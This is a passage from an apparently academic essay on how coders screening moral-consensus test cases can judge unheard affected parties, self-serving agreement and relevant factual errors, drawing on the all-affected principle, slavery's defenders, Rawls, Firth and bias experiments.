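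Arrhenius, in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered*, shows its appeal with the Barsebäck nuclear plant, which Sweden built on its south coast, across the water from Copenhagen. The Swedish parliament controlled the choice of site. The Danes had hardly any influence over it, although all of Copenhagen lay within 40 kilometres of the reactor and an accident might have hurt them most.

*Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (Goodin, 2007) identifies a flaw in the usual form of the principle. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) explains it with two options, one that would change only A's situation and one that would change only B's. If only those whom the decision actually affects may take part, A should decide if the first option wins, and B should decide if the second does. So nobody can tell who was entitled to decide until the decision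 has been made, and that decision may depend on who makes it, because A and B might well choose differently.

Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) extends this to every outcome of every possible agenda, and accepts that in an ideal world everybody would vote on everything. Lagerspetz thinks this is the only coherent reading of the principle, but that it makes the principle useless for its original purpose of drawing boundaries between groups of voters.

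A coder has to decide which alternatives to consider, although she doesn't have to settle who chooses an electorate. Suppose a case describes a council that spends its surplus on a swimming pool. The pool affects swimmers, and perhaps neighbours who dislike noise. If the council could have repaired a care home instead, its residents lost something too, although the case never mentions them. The money could also have bought mosquito nets for people on another continent. If the coder counts everyone who might have gained from some other use of the money, she will find unheard parties in every case, and the test won't distinguish between cases.

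So she needs a cut-off, and theorists usually supply one by adding a word such as "relevantly" or "significantly". Arrhenius, who defends the principle, would measure relevant effects by consulting people's considered judgments about which effects are important enough to give someone a say. He doubts that well-being alone would do, because a man may be so disgusted by his neighbours' sex lives that his well-being suffers, but he should still have no power over them. *The boundaries of transnational democracy* agrees that defining "affected" requires such judgments, and rejects the principle partly because any account of being affected "must rest on some disputable theory of interests".

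### What slavery's defenders conceded

Many defenders of slavery argued that it was good for the people it enslaved, which treats those people as affected parties. John C. Calhoun told the Senate in 1837 that slavery was a positive good and had improved the condition of enslaved people, and twenty years later George Fitzhugh called them the happiest people in the world. These claims were false, but nobody would bother to make them if they thought that enslaved people had no interests, or that the audience would not care about those interests at all. Others did talk as if enslaved people did not count. In the Dred Scott case of 1857, Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote that the founders' generation had thought black people had no rights that a white man needed to respect.

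Others explained away the evidence. Running away was about the clearest complaint an enslaved person could make, but in 1851 the physician Samuel Cartwright proposed that it was a symptom of a disease he called drapetomania.

Such writers were trying to win over opponents and had good reason to sound benevolent, so they may tell us little about what an ordinary planter believed. Still, in public they mostly misdescribed enslaved people's interests or gave them very little weight, and seldom denied that those interests existed.

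This helps screening, because a coder in Fitzhugh's town could flag the verdict on slavery without being an abolitionist. She would only need to believe that enslaved people's interests count for something, which Fitzhugh assumes in his own argument, and to notice that nobody had asked them. That belief is much weaker than the conclusion that slavery is wrong, and a defender of slavery could accept it without giving up his view. Fitzhugh would probably reply that the masters had spoken for enslaved people, and the dispute would then be about what counts as being heard.

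### Animals, fetuses and people not yet born

Coder A could try the same approach with farm animals. Most people who accept cages for hens also think it wrong to torture a hen for fun. If they think so because torture harms the hen, they already grant that her interests count for something, and coder A can flag the case about cages without relying on an unusual theory. But they may have a different reason, such as Immanuel Kant's view that cruelty to animals is wrong because it makes people harsher towards one another. Someone who holds that view can condemn the torture, accept the cages and deny that the hen is an affected party in either case.

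With fetuses, there is less common ground. Many people who accept early abortion think the fetus has no interests yet, rather than interests of little weight. Their opponents usually appeal to the kind of being a fetus is or to the life it would have, and seldom to what it can feel. A discovery about when the nervous system starts to work might change some people's minds on each side, but a coder could not use it to decide which side is right about what an interest is.

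Almost everyone agrees that people born 300 years from now will have interests that count, but it is less clear whether anyone can affect them now. One reason someone might doubt it is a puzzle from Derek Parfit. A large change in energy policy alters where people work and whom they meet, and so which children are born. After a few generations, everyone alive under a wasteful policy may be someone who would never have existed under a thrifty one, so it is hard to say that the wasteful policy made them worse off.

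Even the causal sense of "affected" can involve a philosophical dispute. The coder can include people in the far future if shaping the conditions they live in counts as affecting them, but she may have to leave them out if a practice affects people only when it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

### Gods and the dead

In *The Narrowing Circle*, Gwern argues that the common description of moral history as an expanding circle of concern leaves out everything that societies have stopped caring about. Ancient societies gave enormous attention to gods and spirits, and modern ones have dropped nearly all of them. Gwern's other examples include fetuses, prisoners, estates and graves. Gwern thinks people assume their conclusion when they count widening as progress but explain narrowing by saying that whatever they left out does not exist or was never a proper object of concern.

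That is a fair complaint about anyone who cites the expanding circle as proof that moral opinion has improved. It works less well against a coder who doesn't count Zeus as an affected party. Whether Zeus exists is not a moral question, and if he doesn't exist, no practice has ever harmed him. But many people believe in some god, and a coder who does might flag a consensus that blasphemy hurts nobody, even if she shares all her moral principles with an atheist coder.

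Many people leave instructions for after their death. Suppose a museum displays the bones of people who had asked to stay buried, and nearly every respondent finds this acceptable. Everyone can agree on these facts, but to decide whether an affected party went unheard, the coder must take a view on whether people can still have interests after death, and whether breaking a wish harms someone who will never know.

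She would flag far too much if she played safe by including every being that any society has ever counted, just as she would if she included everyone whom another use of the council's money might have helped.

### Being heard

After listing the affected parties, the coder has to specify what would count as hearing them. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz distinguishes a right to take part in a decision from having one's interests considered, being represented by an advocate, or getting a chance to plead one's case. The coder could use any of these as her standard.

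Taking part is the easiest to check, since the examiner can look at the list of respondents, but it may achieve very little. Suppose she asks 300 people, 24 of them tenants, about an eviction case. All the tenants object and everybody else approves. Agreement is 92 per cent, so with a threshold of 90 per cent the case stays in the set. The tenants took part, but their answers made no difference to the result.

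Under Arrhenius's version of the all-affected principle, people with more at stake should have more influence. If the examiner counted each tenant's answer five times, agreement would fall to 276 out of 396, or about 70 per cent, and she would drop the case for lack of consensus. But she would have to justify choosing five, which means deciding how much more a home matters to the tenant than the rule matters to everybody else.

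Goodin is less worried about people with nothing at stake, because he assumes they will vote at random and so make no difference to the outcome. Lagerspetz tests this on a thousand people with a stake in a decision and a million without one. He objects that real people often vote from prejudice, trivial interests or a wish to control their neighbours. Random votes also don't cancel exactly. If a million people vote by tossing coins, the gap between the two sides will typically be around 1,000, so a unanimous group of 1,000 would still lose about one time in six. When an examiner surveys the general public, other people's answers can therefore outweigh those of the people a practice affects most, even if she asks every one of them.

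Hens and infants cannot answer a survey, so somebody has to speak for them. Goodin discusses guardians like those courts appoint for children or infirm old people. A good guardian must know the interests of the people in her care and be willing to act on them even when her own interests conflict with theirs. The coder can use this test to answer Fitzhugh's claim that masters were guardians, without first deciding that slavery is wrong. A master might know the people he enslaved quite well, but he gained from keeping them enslaved, and they could have spoken for themselves if anyone had let them.

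Hens are a harder case. A farmer knows a lot about them but makes money from the cages, while a campaigner may want to defend them but know much less. Lagerspetz adds that speaking for someone is related to participation only if that person can authorise the speaker, which a hen cannot do. Researchers can get some evidence from the hens themselves, for instance by measuring how heavy a door a hen will push open to reach a nest. This shows how much she wants the nest, but not how much that should matter.

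Goodin thinks that parents are adequate guardians for people in the near future but not for those in the distant future. If everyone has two children and a generation takes 30 years, a person alive today will have 1,024 descendants in the tenth generation (Goodin mistakenly says 256), each with 1,023 other ancestors of the same rank. Nobody can know what these descendants will want, or feel for them as a parent does. He would rather write duties to the future into law and appoint a commissioner to complain when the state breaches them. A coder could ask whether respondents had at least heard about the long-term effects of what they were approving, but she could not ask whether anyone with real knowledge of the people concerned had spoken for them.

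The ancient gods were better placed to count as affected parties. A passage of Gwern's essay that the Reddit user guzey picked out describes how people respected the gods' expressed wishes and possessions. An Athenian examiner who wanted to know what Apollo thought could consult the oracle at Delphi, though a modern coder would say the answer came from a priestess.

Having one's interests considered is the weakest of these standards, and probably too weak. Fitzhugh considered the interests of enslaved people at book length.

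### Which victims people see

Psychologists have studied how ordinary people decide who counts as a victim. Gray, Young and Waytz argue that most moral judgments fit a template in which one mind harms another, and that people are flexible about where they see minds. On this view, people condemn an act because they see a victim. But people may also find victims for acts they already think wrong, as DeScioli, Gilbert and Kurzban discuss in *Indelible Victims and Persistent Punishers in Moral Cognition* (2012).

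The order in which a coder judges a practice and identifies the people it affects is important for screening. If she first decides that the practice is wrong and then thinks of someone it hurts, her list of affected parties gives her no independent reason to flag the case, because the list depends on her verdict.

The largest recent body of evidence concerns political differences. In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026) asked whom people assume to be especially vulnerable to harm and mistreatment. Their twelve studies included surveys and experiments and had more than 6,000 participants (University at Buffalo, 2026). They grouped the possible victims into the Environment, the Othered, the Powerful and the Divine.

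People's assumptions about vulnerability predicted their moral judgments, implicit attitudes and charitable behaviour. These assumptions also helped explain the link between ideology and moral judgment. Moral foundations theory, which attributes political disagreement to different basic moral concerns, usually explained that link less well. Liberals tended to divide people into very vulnerable groups and hardly vulnerable ones, while conservatives tended to think everyone was at roughly similar risk.

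*Moral Disagreement across Politics*, an earlier version of the work by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, reported eight studies. All the participants lived in the United States, and most samples were not nationally representative. The researchers also call their four themes ad hoc. They did not ask anyone to code cases for a test, so it is still a guess, though a good one, that a liberal coder and a conservative coder would flag different cases.

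The studies cannot show on their own whether "affected party" is a moral concept or the coders are biased, because calling a coder biased requires knowing the right answer. In some disputes, the right answer can be found. Nobody denies that police officers and immigrants have interests that count. If two coders disagree about how often each group comes to harm, they can check the figures, and a coder who ignores them is biased. But coders may agree on the figures and still disagree about whether a particular injury was mistreatment, which is a moral question. Nor can figures settle whether a river or a god can be a victim. The vulnerability scales therefore seem to pick up both factual and moral disagreement.

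*Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims* includes experiments in which changing people's assumptions about vulnerability changed their moral evaluations, so beliefs about victims can come before moral judgments, though the experiments don't show that they usually do. Womick and colleagues also report that people see some harm even in a story of consensual incest that its author designed to be harmless. These people may have noticed a risk that he had overlooked, or felt that the act was wrong and then looked for a victim.

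An examiner could check whether a particular coder bases her answer about affected parties on her moral verdict. The examiner would need two cases in which the same thing happens to the same people, but the coder approves of only one. For example, a landlord evicts tenants so that he can sell to a casino, or a council evicts them to build a hospital. In both cases, the tenants lose their homes and nobody asked them. If the coder says that affected parties went unheard in the casino case but not in the hospital case, she is probably basing her answer on her verdict. If she says so in both, this is less likely.

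### Two thinner definitions

To avoid this, an examiner could define an affected party as anyone who can complain about the practice. This works rather well for slavery. Enslaved people ran away and petitioned for their freedom, and some who escaped published accounts of their lives. A coder could therefore flag the case without holding any theory of moral status.

The definition has to be based on the ability to complain, though, not the freedom to do so. Otherwise it would exclude an enslaved person who expects a whipping for complaining, and the marker would miss the people whom others have silenced most thoroughly. A definition based on ability still excludes everyone who cannot speak, and it includes anyone with a grievance, even a burglar or a man who objects to his neighbours' sex lives. Lagerspetz notes how hard it is to define harm so that it excludes such grievances without telling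 people what is good for them.

Alternatively, the examiner could count any sentient being, meaning one that can feel pleasure or pain. This criterion includes hens and infants, and biologists can investigate which beings meet it.

| | Can they complain? | Are they sentient? | What people dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enslaved people | Yes, often at great risk | Yes | Today, almost nothing |
| Hens | Not in words | Probably | Whether their suffering counts |
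| Fetuses | No | Probably not early in pregnancy | Whether they have interests yet |
| People in the far future | No | Not yet | Whether anyone can affect them now |
| The dead | No, though some left instructions | No | Whether interests outlast death |
| Gods | Only through priests | Unknown | Whether they exist |

Sentience is much easier to investigate than moral status, though some cases, such as insects, are doubtful. But an examiner who uses sentience to decide who counts as an affected party has already taken a side. In the ten-case test, she would tell every coder to treat the farm animal cases as coder A did, and to leave in abortion cases that concern early pregnancy. J1 would then pass and J2 would fail, even if coder B did the coding. Coders would agree more often because the examiner had settled the disputed question for them.

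J2's supporters would at least know this before the test began. They could read the definition, work out whom it helped and object to it, which is harder when a coder makes the same assumption without stating it. The examiner might respond by adding fetuses to the list by name. That would remove both pairs of cases, and both judges would pass the test on the remaining six, but the certificate would cover neither farm animals nor abortion.

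## Which interests count as self-serving

Planters approved of slavery and made their living from it. People who had escaped slavery condemned it, and abolition would have protected them from recapture and freed the relatives they had left behind. Both groups had a stake in the verdict, so a coder who distrusts the planters' agreement because of that stake needs a reason to treat the escapees' agreement differently.

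### Gain, cause and entitlement

People who call a moral opinion self-serving may mean only that its holder benefits if others accept it. They may also mean that the holder believes it because of that benefit and would think differently without it. Often they imply that the holder isn't entitled to the benefit, which is why the word sounds like a reproach.

A person can benefit from a moral opinion without holding it for that reason. A nurse who thinks that nurses deserve higher pay stands to gain from that opinion, but she may have held it since before she trained. An opinion held out of self-interest can also be correct. A widow may believe that pension funds should keep their promises because she depends on one, and she is still entitled to her pension.

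The marker requires only that people had a self-serving motive to approve of a practice, not that the motive caused their approval. A planter had a motive to approve of slavery even if he would have approved of it anyway. But coders could easily confuse the two, and which one they look for changes which cases they flag.

| What "self-serving" means | Planters who approve of slavery | Escaped people who condemn it | What the coder has to know |
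|---|---|---|---|
| They gain from the verdict | Flag | Flag | What each group would win or lose |
| The gain causes their belief | Flag, if they would otherwise disapprove | Flag, if they would otherwise approve | What they would think without the stake |
| They are not entitled to the gain | Flag | Keep | Whether slavery is wrong |

### Victims have interests too

Suppose an examiner visits a settlement of people who have escaped from slavery and asks 200 of them whether an owner may sell a child away from its mother. All 200 say no. Each gains if that view prevails, so a coder who flags any agreement among people who stand to benefit from it will drop the case.

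On this reading, the marker conflicts with the one about unheard parties. The coder can call people's agreement self-serving if the examiner asks those affected by a practice, and can call them unheard if the examiner leaves them out. As a result, no case that affects anyone would pass the screening.

A milder rule would flag a case only when nearly everyone who agrees stands to gain. Debtors and creditors both think people should repay loans, so that case would stay in the set, and the coder would not have to decide who deserves what. The rule would still drop the settlement's verdict on slavery along with the planters'. An examiner could accept losing both, but she would be giving the judgment of the people who knew slavery best no more credit than that of their owners.

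That seems mistaken, partly because an enslaved woman's stake in abolition is also evidence for it: she condemns slavery for what it does to her, and that harm is a large part of what makes slavery wrong. A planter could reply that abolition would ruin him and that his ruin matters too. It does matter a little, so both are responding to something relevant. To tell them apart, the coder has to say that the woman's loss is much greater, or that the planter had no right to what he would lose.

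Flagging only people who profit at others' expense doesn't help, because planters said that abolition came at their expense. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it set aside £20 million to compensate the owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. To call a planter's gain from slavery illegitimate and an enslaved woman's gain from abolition legitimate, the coder has to assume that the planter was never entitled to her labour, which is what abolitionists were trying to prove.

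She might avoid mentioning rights in the baseline by asking how each of them would have fared if the other had never existed. The planter would have been poorer without the woman, and she would have been free without him, so the arrangement benefits him at her expense. This test gives the right answer about slavery, but it would also flag as self-serving an agreement among severely disabled people that the state ought to pay for their care, since they gain from taxpayers who would be richer without them. It gives no clear answer about farmed hens, which would not exist without the farmer.

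Common ground with George Fitzhugh helped with the marker about unheard parties, but there is none on entitlement. He could not admit that owners had no right to enslaved people's labour without giving up his whole position.

### Rawls's competent judges

In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, the philosopher John Rawls (1951) tried to say whose moral judgments to trust without first deciding which moral principles are right. He proposed collecting the judgments of competent people and looking for principles that would reproduce them. One reason to accept such a principle would be that competent judges seem to apply it. Rawls saw that this reasoning would be circular if he defined a competent judge as someone who accepts the principle.

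So he listed traits instead. A competent judge has at least ordinary intelligence and knows what an average person would know, as well as the facts of the case. He weighs reasons on both sides, is willing to change his mind and tries to allow for his own prejudices. He also understands the interests in conflict, through experience or imagination, and considers each as carefully as if it were his own.

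This person's judgments count only if they meet certain conditions. He must be safe from the consequences of his verdict and must not stand to gain from it "in any immediate and personal way". The case must involve a real conflict of interests and should preferably not be very difficult. He must have looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned must have had a fair chance to state their side. He must feel certain of the verdict without having worked it out from a principle, and other competent judges must decide similar cases in the same way.

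Each of the three fragility markers has a counterpart among these conditions. Rawls also answers the difficulty about victims by separating judges from parties. Neither the planter nor the enslaved woman may judge slavery, since each stands to gain, but both must be heard. Nobody has to decide beforehand whose gain is legitimate. Moral evaluation sets lack this separation, because the respondents who supply the answers act as judges and are often parties too.

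Rawls kept much moral content out of his criteria. He defends excluding judgments from which the judge stands to gain by saying that fear and partiality are known obstacles to working out what is just. Someone might object on similar grounds to a chemist testing a drug when she owns shares in its maker. Rawls also rejects ideologies that reserve competence to judge for one race or class, because race and class have no known connection with the ability to know anything. That is a factual claim, and a planter who denied it would have been mistaken.

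Some moral content remains, however. Somebody has to decide who "all concerned" are. Rawls speaks only of human interests, so nobody has to state the hens' side. A judge must also treat every interest as if it were his own. Someone who thinks his family or race should come first cannot do that sincerely, so he may fail to qualify before giving any verdict.

Alican (2017) goes further in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, arguing that the procedure is meant to be objective but keeps producing the liberal principles Rawls favoured. He points to the phrase about a fair opportunity for all concerned as a sign that Rawls already had fairness in mind. He also thinks that a method restricted to judgments on which competent people agree may justify little except what is already widely accepted. This second complaint applies to screening too, since a heavily screened set might contain only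 cases about promises and theft. The first should worry an examiner less, because she is sorting cases rather than deriving a theory of justice, and a commitment to hearing both sides is a very mild moral premise.

Applied literally to a survey, though, the bar on gain would exclude hardly anyone. A planter who ticks "permissible" beside an invented case earns nothing by ticking it. He profits from the practice, and from living among people who approve of it. To flag his answer, the coder has to count gains that are less immediate, and then decide how remote a gain can be before it stops counting. (Rawls himself would have thrown out the invented case.)

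### What is in someone's interest

Rawls defines an interest as any need, want or liking for some good, so a planter who wanted the money from slavery had an interest in it. But many abolitionists said that slavery also damaged the owners by making them cruel, and Frederick Douglass wrote that it had injured his mistress in Baltimore as much as it injured him. If being decent is in people's interest whether or not they want to be, it is less obvious that planters gained from slavery.

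The political theorists William Connolly and Steven Lukes argued in books published in 1974 that such disputes are partly about values. Connolly counted "interest" among the essentially contested concepts, whose proper use people keep disputing because they disagree about what matters as well as about the facts. He proposed that one policy is more in a person's real interest than another if that person, after experiencing the results of both, would choose the results of the first for himself.

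Lukes tied different ideas of interest to different political outlooks. He thought liberals identify people's interests with the wants they currently express, while reformists also count wants that the political system keeps hidden. Lukes took a view he called radical. On this view, the system may have shaped people's present wants in its favor, so their interests depend on what they would want if they could choose freely.

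The coder's choice between these ideas can reverse her view of a case. Suppose that women in a certain village may not own land, and that 95 per cent of the women say this is right. If the coder judges their interests by what they want, and they want to live as custom prescribes, the rule serves their interests and their agreement looks self-serving. If she judges their interests by property, they lose from the rule, so their support for it is unusually impressive. If she follows Lukes, she may conclude that the rule harms them and that growing up under it taught them to approve of it.

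In many cases, this choice makes no difference. A landlord who could charge a new tenant twice the rent gains from a permissive eviction rule by almost any standard. The choice matters when people have learned to want what they get.

### Measuring the bias with random roles

To judge whether a gain causes a belief, a coder can draw on many experiments that don't require anyone to decide who deserves what. In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) gave 98 business students 27 pages about a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The motorcyclist was suing the driver for $100,000. The researchers randomly assigned one student in each pair to play the plaintiff and the other to play the defendant, and both knew that the other side had read the same pages.

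The students had 30 minutes to settle, and each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes without a deal. If they did not settle, they got the award a judge had made after reading the same material. Their results affected their course grades. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award, with a reward for a close guess, and said what settlement would be fair.

The judge had awarded $30,560. In the 26 pairs who received no further help, the plaintiff's guess exceeded the defendant's by an average of $21,783, and 35 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. Across both arms of the experiment, the guesses differed by an average of about $6,600 in pairs who settled and $41,800 in pairs who did not.

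Autor's (2006) lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describe an earlier version that varied when people learned their roles. Some learned them before reading the case, and others only after reading it and giving their estimates. Those who knew their roles from the start settled less often, which suggests they had read the evidence in their own favour.

In *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, Hippel and Hoeppner (2019) repeated this experiment in a computer laboratory. They found a difference in the same direction, which seemed to arise from how people weighed the legal arguments. But it was much smaller than the original, and a Bayesian analysis of the new data favoured no effect. They still count the replication as a success. A more cautious reading is that when people learn their role matters less than the original experiment suggested.

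Self-interest can shift judgments of fairness as well as predictions of what a judge will award. Babcock and colleagues describe a 1979 study by Messick and Sentis, who asked people to imagine that one worker had been paid $25 for seven hours and another had worked ten. People who imagined themselves as the ten-hour worker thought $35.24 was fair pay for the ten hours, while those who imagined themselves as the seven-hour worker thought $30.29 was fair.

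### What random roles can and cannot show

In real disputes, people often choose the side that suits their opinions. Lawyers' forecasts favour their own clients, but this may be partly because lawyers have some choice about whom to represent. When sides are assigned at random, the two groups should be alike on average except for their roles, so a consistent gap between them must come from the roles.

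*Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) points out that we can detect this bias without knowing the right answer. An outcome has only one true probability, so if two groups' forecasts differ, at least one group is wrong. The same reasoning applies to fairness, as it did to the landlords and tenants who disagreed about an eviction.

The gap does not show which side is wrong. In the study by Messick and Sentis, paying both workers at the same hourly rate would give the ten-hour worker $35.71. If equal hourly pay is fair, the people judging their own wages were almost exactly right, and those judging someone else's were $5 too low. A reader who assumed that people exaggerate their own claims would then have blamed the wrong group. But judging equal hourly pay to be fair requires a moral premise.

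The experiments also do not always separate the effect of gain from the effect of taking a side. Spamann studied 391 law students who argued a real insider-trading case in class, with roles assigned more or less at random. More than half of those who had represented the government predicted that it would win, compared with fewer than a fifth of those who had represented the defendant. The share among students who played judges was in between. Most students had known their roles for 40 minutes or less, and they gained nothing if their side won. Spamann therefore prefers to call the bias role-induced, and a coder who looks only for profits would miss it.

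Experimenters cannot, and should not, randomly assign people to be planters or slaves. Historians can compare planters with other people, but planters' sons inherited their fathers' arguments as well as their land, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of self-interest from that of upbringing. Field studies of milder conflicts have the same weakness. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reports biased views of fairness among teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. Autor notes that negotiators may have answered strategically, and that something other than their interests may explain why they disagreed.

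An experiment on meat-eating could randomly assign people beef or lentils for lunch, but one lunch is a tiny stake compared with a lifetime's habits, and nobody can be assigned the cow's position. Random roles reveal bias because researchers can compare people on opposite sides, but in a society where nearly everybody eats meat, nearly all the respondents are on the same side. If Spamann's students had all represented the government, he would have seen a majority predict that it would win and had no sign that their role had biased them.

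The experiments give coders a good general reason to worry about one-sided agreement, but they cannot show how much of a particular consensus is due to self-interest, or whether it would have formed anyway.

### Why coders see other people's interests first

After deciding what counts as a gain, a coder still has to notice it. Babcock and colleagues report that negotiators in the motorcycle case who were told about self-serving bias expected to find it in their opponents but seemed to think they were immune themselves. The warning reduced neither the bias nor the number of failed negotiations.

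The psychologist Emily Pronin and her colleagues call this the bias blind spot. Most people believe that others are biased but that they themselves are objective. Part of Pronin's explanation is that people look for bias in themselves by introspection, which seldom finds any, but judge others by their behaviour and circumstances. A coder who examines why she eats meat will find reasons for it, but she cannot examine a planter's thoughts in the same way, so she looks at his financial accounts instead.

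She is therefore likely to flag agreements that benefit planters, landlords or, if she has political views, her opponents, and to overlook those that benefit people like herself. If the examiner and most respondents share her position, nobody else may notice these agreements either, and those are the cases that screening most needs to catch.

Telling her to be objective would probably not help much. Spamann reminded half the students in two of his classes that they were now giving an opinion as neutral observers, and he found no effect on their predictions. Paying for accuracy may not help either. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, cite an experiment in which participants could earn 100 euros for an accurate forecast and were no less biased. More background information can even increase the bias, as Thompson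 and Loewenstein (1992) found in a simulated wage dispute in *Egocentric interpretations of fairness*.

Asking people to list the weaknesses of their own case has worked better. Babcock and colleagues had half of their pairs do this before negotiating. In these pairs, the two sides' guesses differed by only $4,676 on average, and 4 per cent of the pairs failed to settle. A coder could similarly list everything that she and people like her gain from a verdict before deciding whether to flag it.

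Nobody seems to have tried this exercise with coders, and the other evidence on it is mixed. According to Stark and Milyavsky, researchers who tried it with practising lawyers in real cases could not reproduce the benefit. In their own experiment with 468 law students, it reduced bias in predictions of what a court would award, but bias persisted in the students' views of a fair settlement. So the exercise may help a coder who only has to say who gains, but it is less likely to help one who has to say who is entitled to gain, because that is a judgment of fairness.

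These results suggest that an examiner should not put much trust in using the same exercise to screen cases, by asking respondents for the best objections to their verdict and keeping a case if they still agree. A biased view of what is fair can survive the exercise, so continued agreement would not show that self-interest had played no part.

### Disinterested third parties

Rawls's separation of judges from parties suggests another repair. The examiner could look for people with no stake in a practice and keep the case only if those people agree with the consensus. Roderick Firth, writing a year after Rawls, included disinterestedness in his definition of an ideal observer.

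This works for many ordinary disputes. A homeowner in another country gains nothing from a local rule on evictions, so landlords and tenants could both accept her as neutral. If she and others like her share the landlords' view, the landlords' profits are a less convincing explanation for it.

As a practice spreads, people with no stake in it become harder to find. A mill worker in Manchester in 1850 might never have met an enslaved person, but her job depended on slave-grown cotton. Most people eat meat, and a farmer might say that vegetarians have a stake too, because they want to think their sacrifice was worthwhile. The coder has to decide whether that kind of pride is an interest, which raises the disagreement between Rawls's definition and its rivals again.

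The hardest case for this repair is the majority of white Southerners, who owned no slaves. If only financial interests count, many of them look disinterested, yet a great many approved of slavery. An examiner who relied on their agreement would have kept the slavery cases in her set, with the slaveholders' answers. She could reply that they did gain from slavery, because it gave even the poorest white man a higher status than somebody else. That probably was a gain, but a coder in that society would have had trouble recognizing it, since the ranking would have seemed natural to her.

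People without a stake may also lack the knowledge that Rawls demands. A tenant who has been evicted knows firsthand what it is like, while an outsider has to imagine it. On abortion, men who will never father another child have less at stake than women who might become pregnant, but many women would consider those men the least suited to judge.

To pick out third parties, the coder must also know who the parties are. If hens count, a person who eats eggs is a party to a dispute with them and can hardly judge it neutrally, but otherwise he is only a customer with a view about farming. Any disagreement about who counts as an affected party is therefore also a disagreement about who is disinterested.

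Agreement from people who lose by a verdict is better evidence than agreement from people with nothing at stake. Some planters concluded that slavery was wrong and freed the people they held, at great expense. The coder can recognise that they lost money without deciding who was entitled to what. But defenders of slavery could also cite people who agreed with them against their own interests, namely enslaved people who said they were content. A man who praised his owner within the owner's hearing may have been avoiding a whipping, which is why Rawls requires that a judge be safe from the consequences of his verdict. That condition does not exclude someone who can speak safely and sincerely says he is content because he has never been allowed to want anything else.

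## Which facts matter to a moral verdict

Factual error looks like the easiest marker to apply without taking a moral side. A coder can look up whether caged hens break their bones, and her opinion of cages should not affect what she finds.

But people hold false beliefs about almost everything. Suppose 95 per cent of a town approves of keeping hens in small cages, and most of these people also believe brown eggs are more nutritious than white ones. It would be silly to flag the case because they are wrong about the eggs. If they also believe that hens feel nothing, the coder has a much better reason to flag it. Both beliefs are false, so she needs some other way to tell which one matters.

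### From a fact to a verdict

She needs a principle that links the fact to the verdict. Hens' pain counts against cages only if causing pain is a reason not to do something. That is a moral claim, but it is easy to overlook because nearly everybody accepts it, at least about people, whereas nobody accepts a similar principle about the colour of eggs.

On disputed questions, people often hold different linking principles, so a discovery that settles the matter for one person may be irrelevant to another. For example, scientists disagree about when a fetus can first feel pain. In 2020 Stuart Derbyshire and John Bockmann, who hold different views on the morality of abortion, jointly argued that some form of pain might be possible well before 24 weeks, which many doctors had treated as the earliest point. The timing matters to someone who thinks a being's interests begin when it starts to feel.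 It matters much less to someone who thinks every human being has a right to life from conception, or that a woman may always refuse to carry a pregnancy. If a town approved of abortion at 20 weeks and turned out to be wrong about fetal pain, a coder would have to choose between these principles to decide whether the mistake was relevant.

Research on animal minds raises the same problem. Pigs can learn to move a cursor on a screen with a joystick, which would surprise many people who approve of pig farming. Jeremy Bentham would not have thought this mattered much, since he wrote in 1789 that the question about animals is whether they can suffer, not whether they can reason or talk. But if cleverer animals have stronger claims to good treatment, this ability is important evidence, and a town that underestimates pigs' intelligence has made a morally relevant mistake.

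The belief that black people were less intelligent than white people looks like the clearest factual error behind American slavery. Thomas Jefferson, who owned hundreds of people, had published his suspicion that it was true. In 1809 he wrote to the French abolitionist Henri Grégoire that he would be glad to see it refuted, but that "whatever be their degree of talent it is no measure of their rights". He added that Isaac Newton's superior intelligence did not make him the master of other people.

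Jefferson did not live by this principle, but almost everyone now accepts it, and this creates a problem for the marker. If intelligence gives nobody a right to own anybody else, slavery would have been just as wrong even if the planters' belief about intelligence had been true. Their mistake had no bearing on whether their verdict was correct, so it was not about a relevant fact. A coder who agrees with Jefferson therefore cannot flag the slavery cases for this error, although it is probably the first one she would think of. To flag them, she would have to adopt a principle she finds repugnant or go by what the planters thought was relevant.

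### Firth's omniscient observer

The philosopher Roderick Firth met a version of this difficulty in 1952, when he tried to define moral words without using any. He proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer has to know the facts, but requiring him to know the relevant ones, as people expect of a judge in court, would make the definition circular. A fact is relevant only if it bears on whether the act is right, and rightness is what the definition was supposed to explain. Ben-Moshe points out in *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* that a theory like this is circular if it defines the observer's qualifications as whatever leads him to the right results.

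Firth avoided the word "relevant" by making his observer omniscient about non-ethical facts. The observer knows the strength of the hens' bones, the price of eggs and the farmer's birthday, so nobody has to sort the facts beforehand. One can then define a fact as relevant if the observer would have reacted differently without it. According to Kawall (2006), in *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories*, the philosopher Richard Brandt thought that a satisfactory analysis of "ethical relevance" was one of the theory's merits.

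A coder cannot copy this solution. Firth himself said that any plausible description of the ideal observer would be a partial description of God, whereas a coder may have only an afternoon for each case. She has to decide whether to spend it reading about bones or birthdays, and she cannot ask the observer which would change his mind.

Kawall replies to critics who say that ordinary people could never know what the observer would think. He argues that people only have to predict the observer's reactions, just as a zoologist can predict what a bat will do without being able to echolocate. One worry is that the observer might judge a white lie by the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri. Kawall sees no reason to take this seriously, partly because admirable people don't reason that way. For example, he sees no sign that Dorothy Day, who helped found the Catholic Worker movement and opened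 a house for the homeless, considered the motion of comets when she decided what to do.

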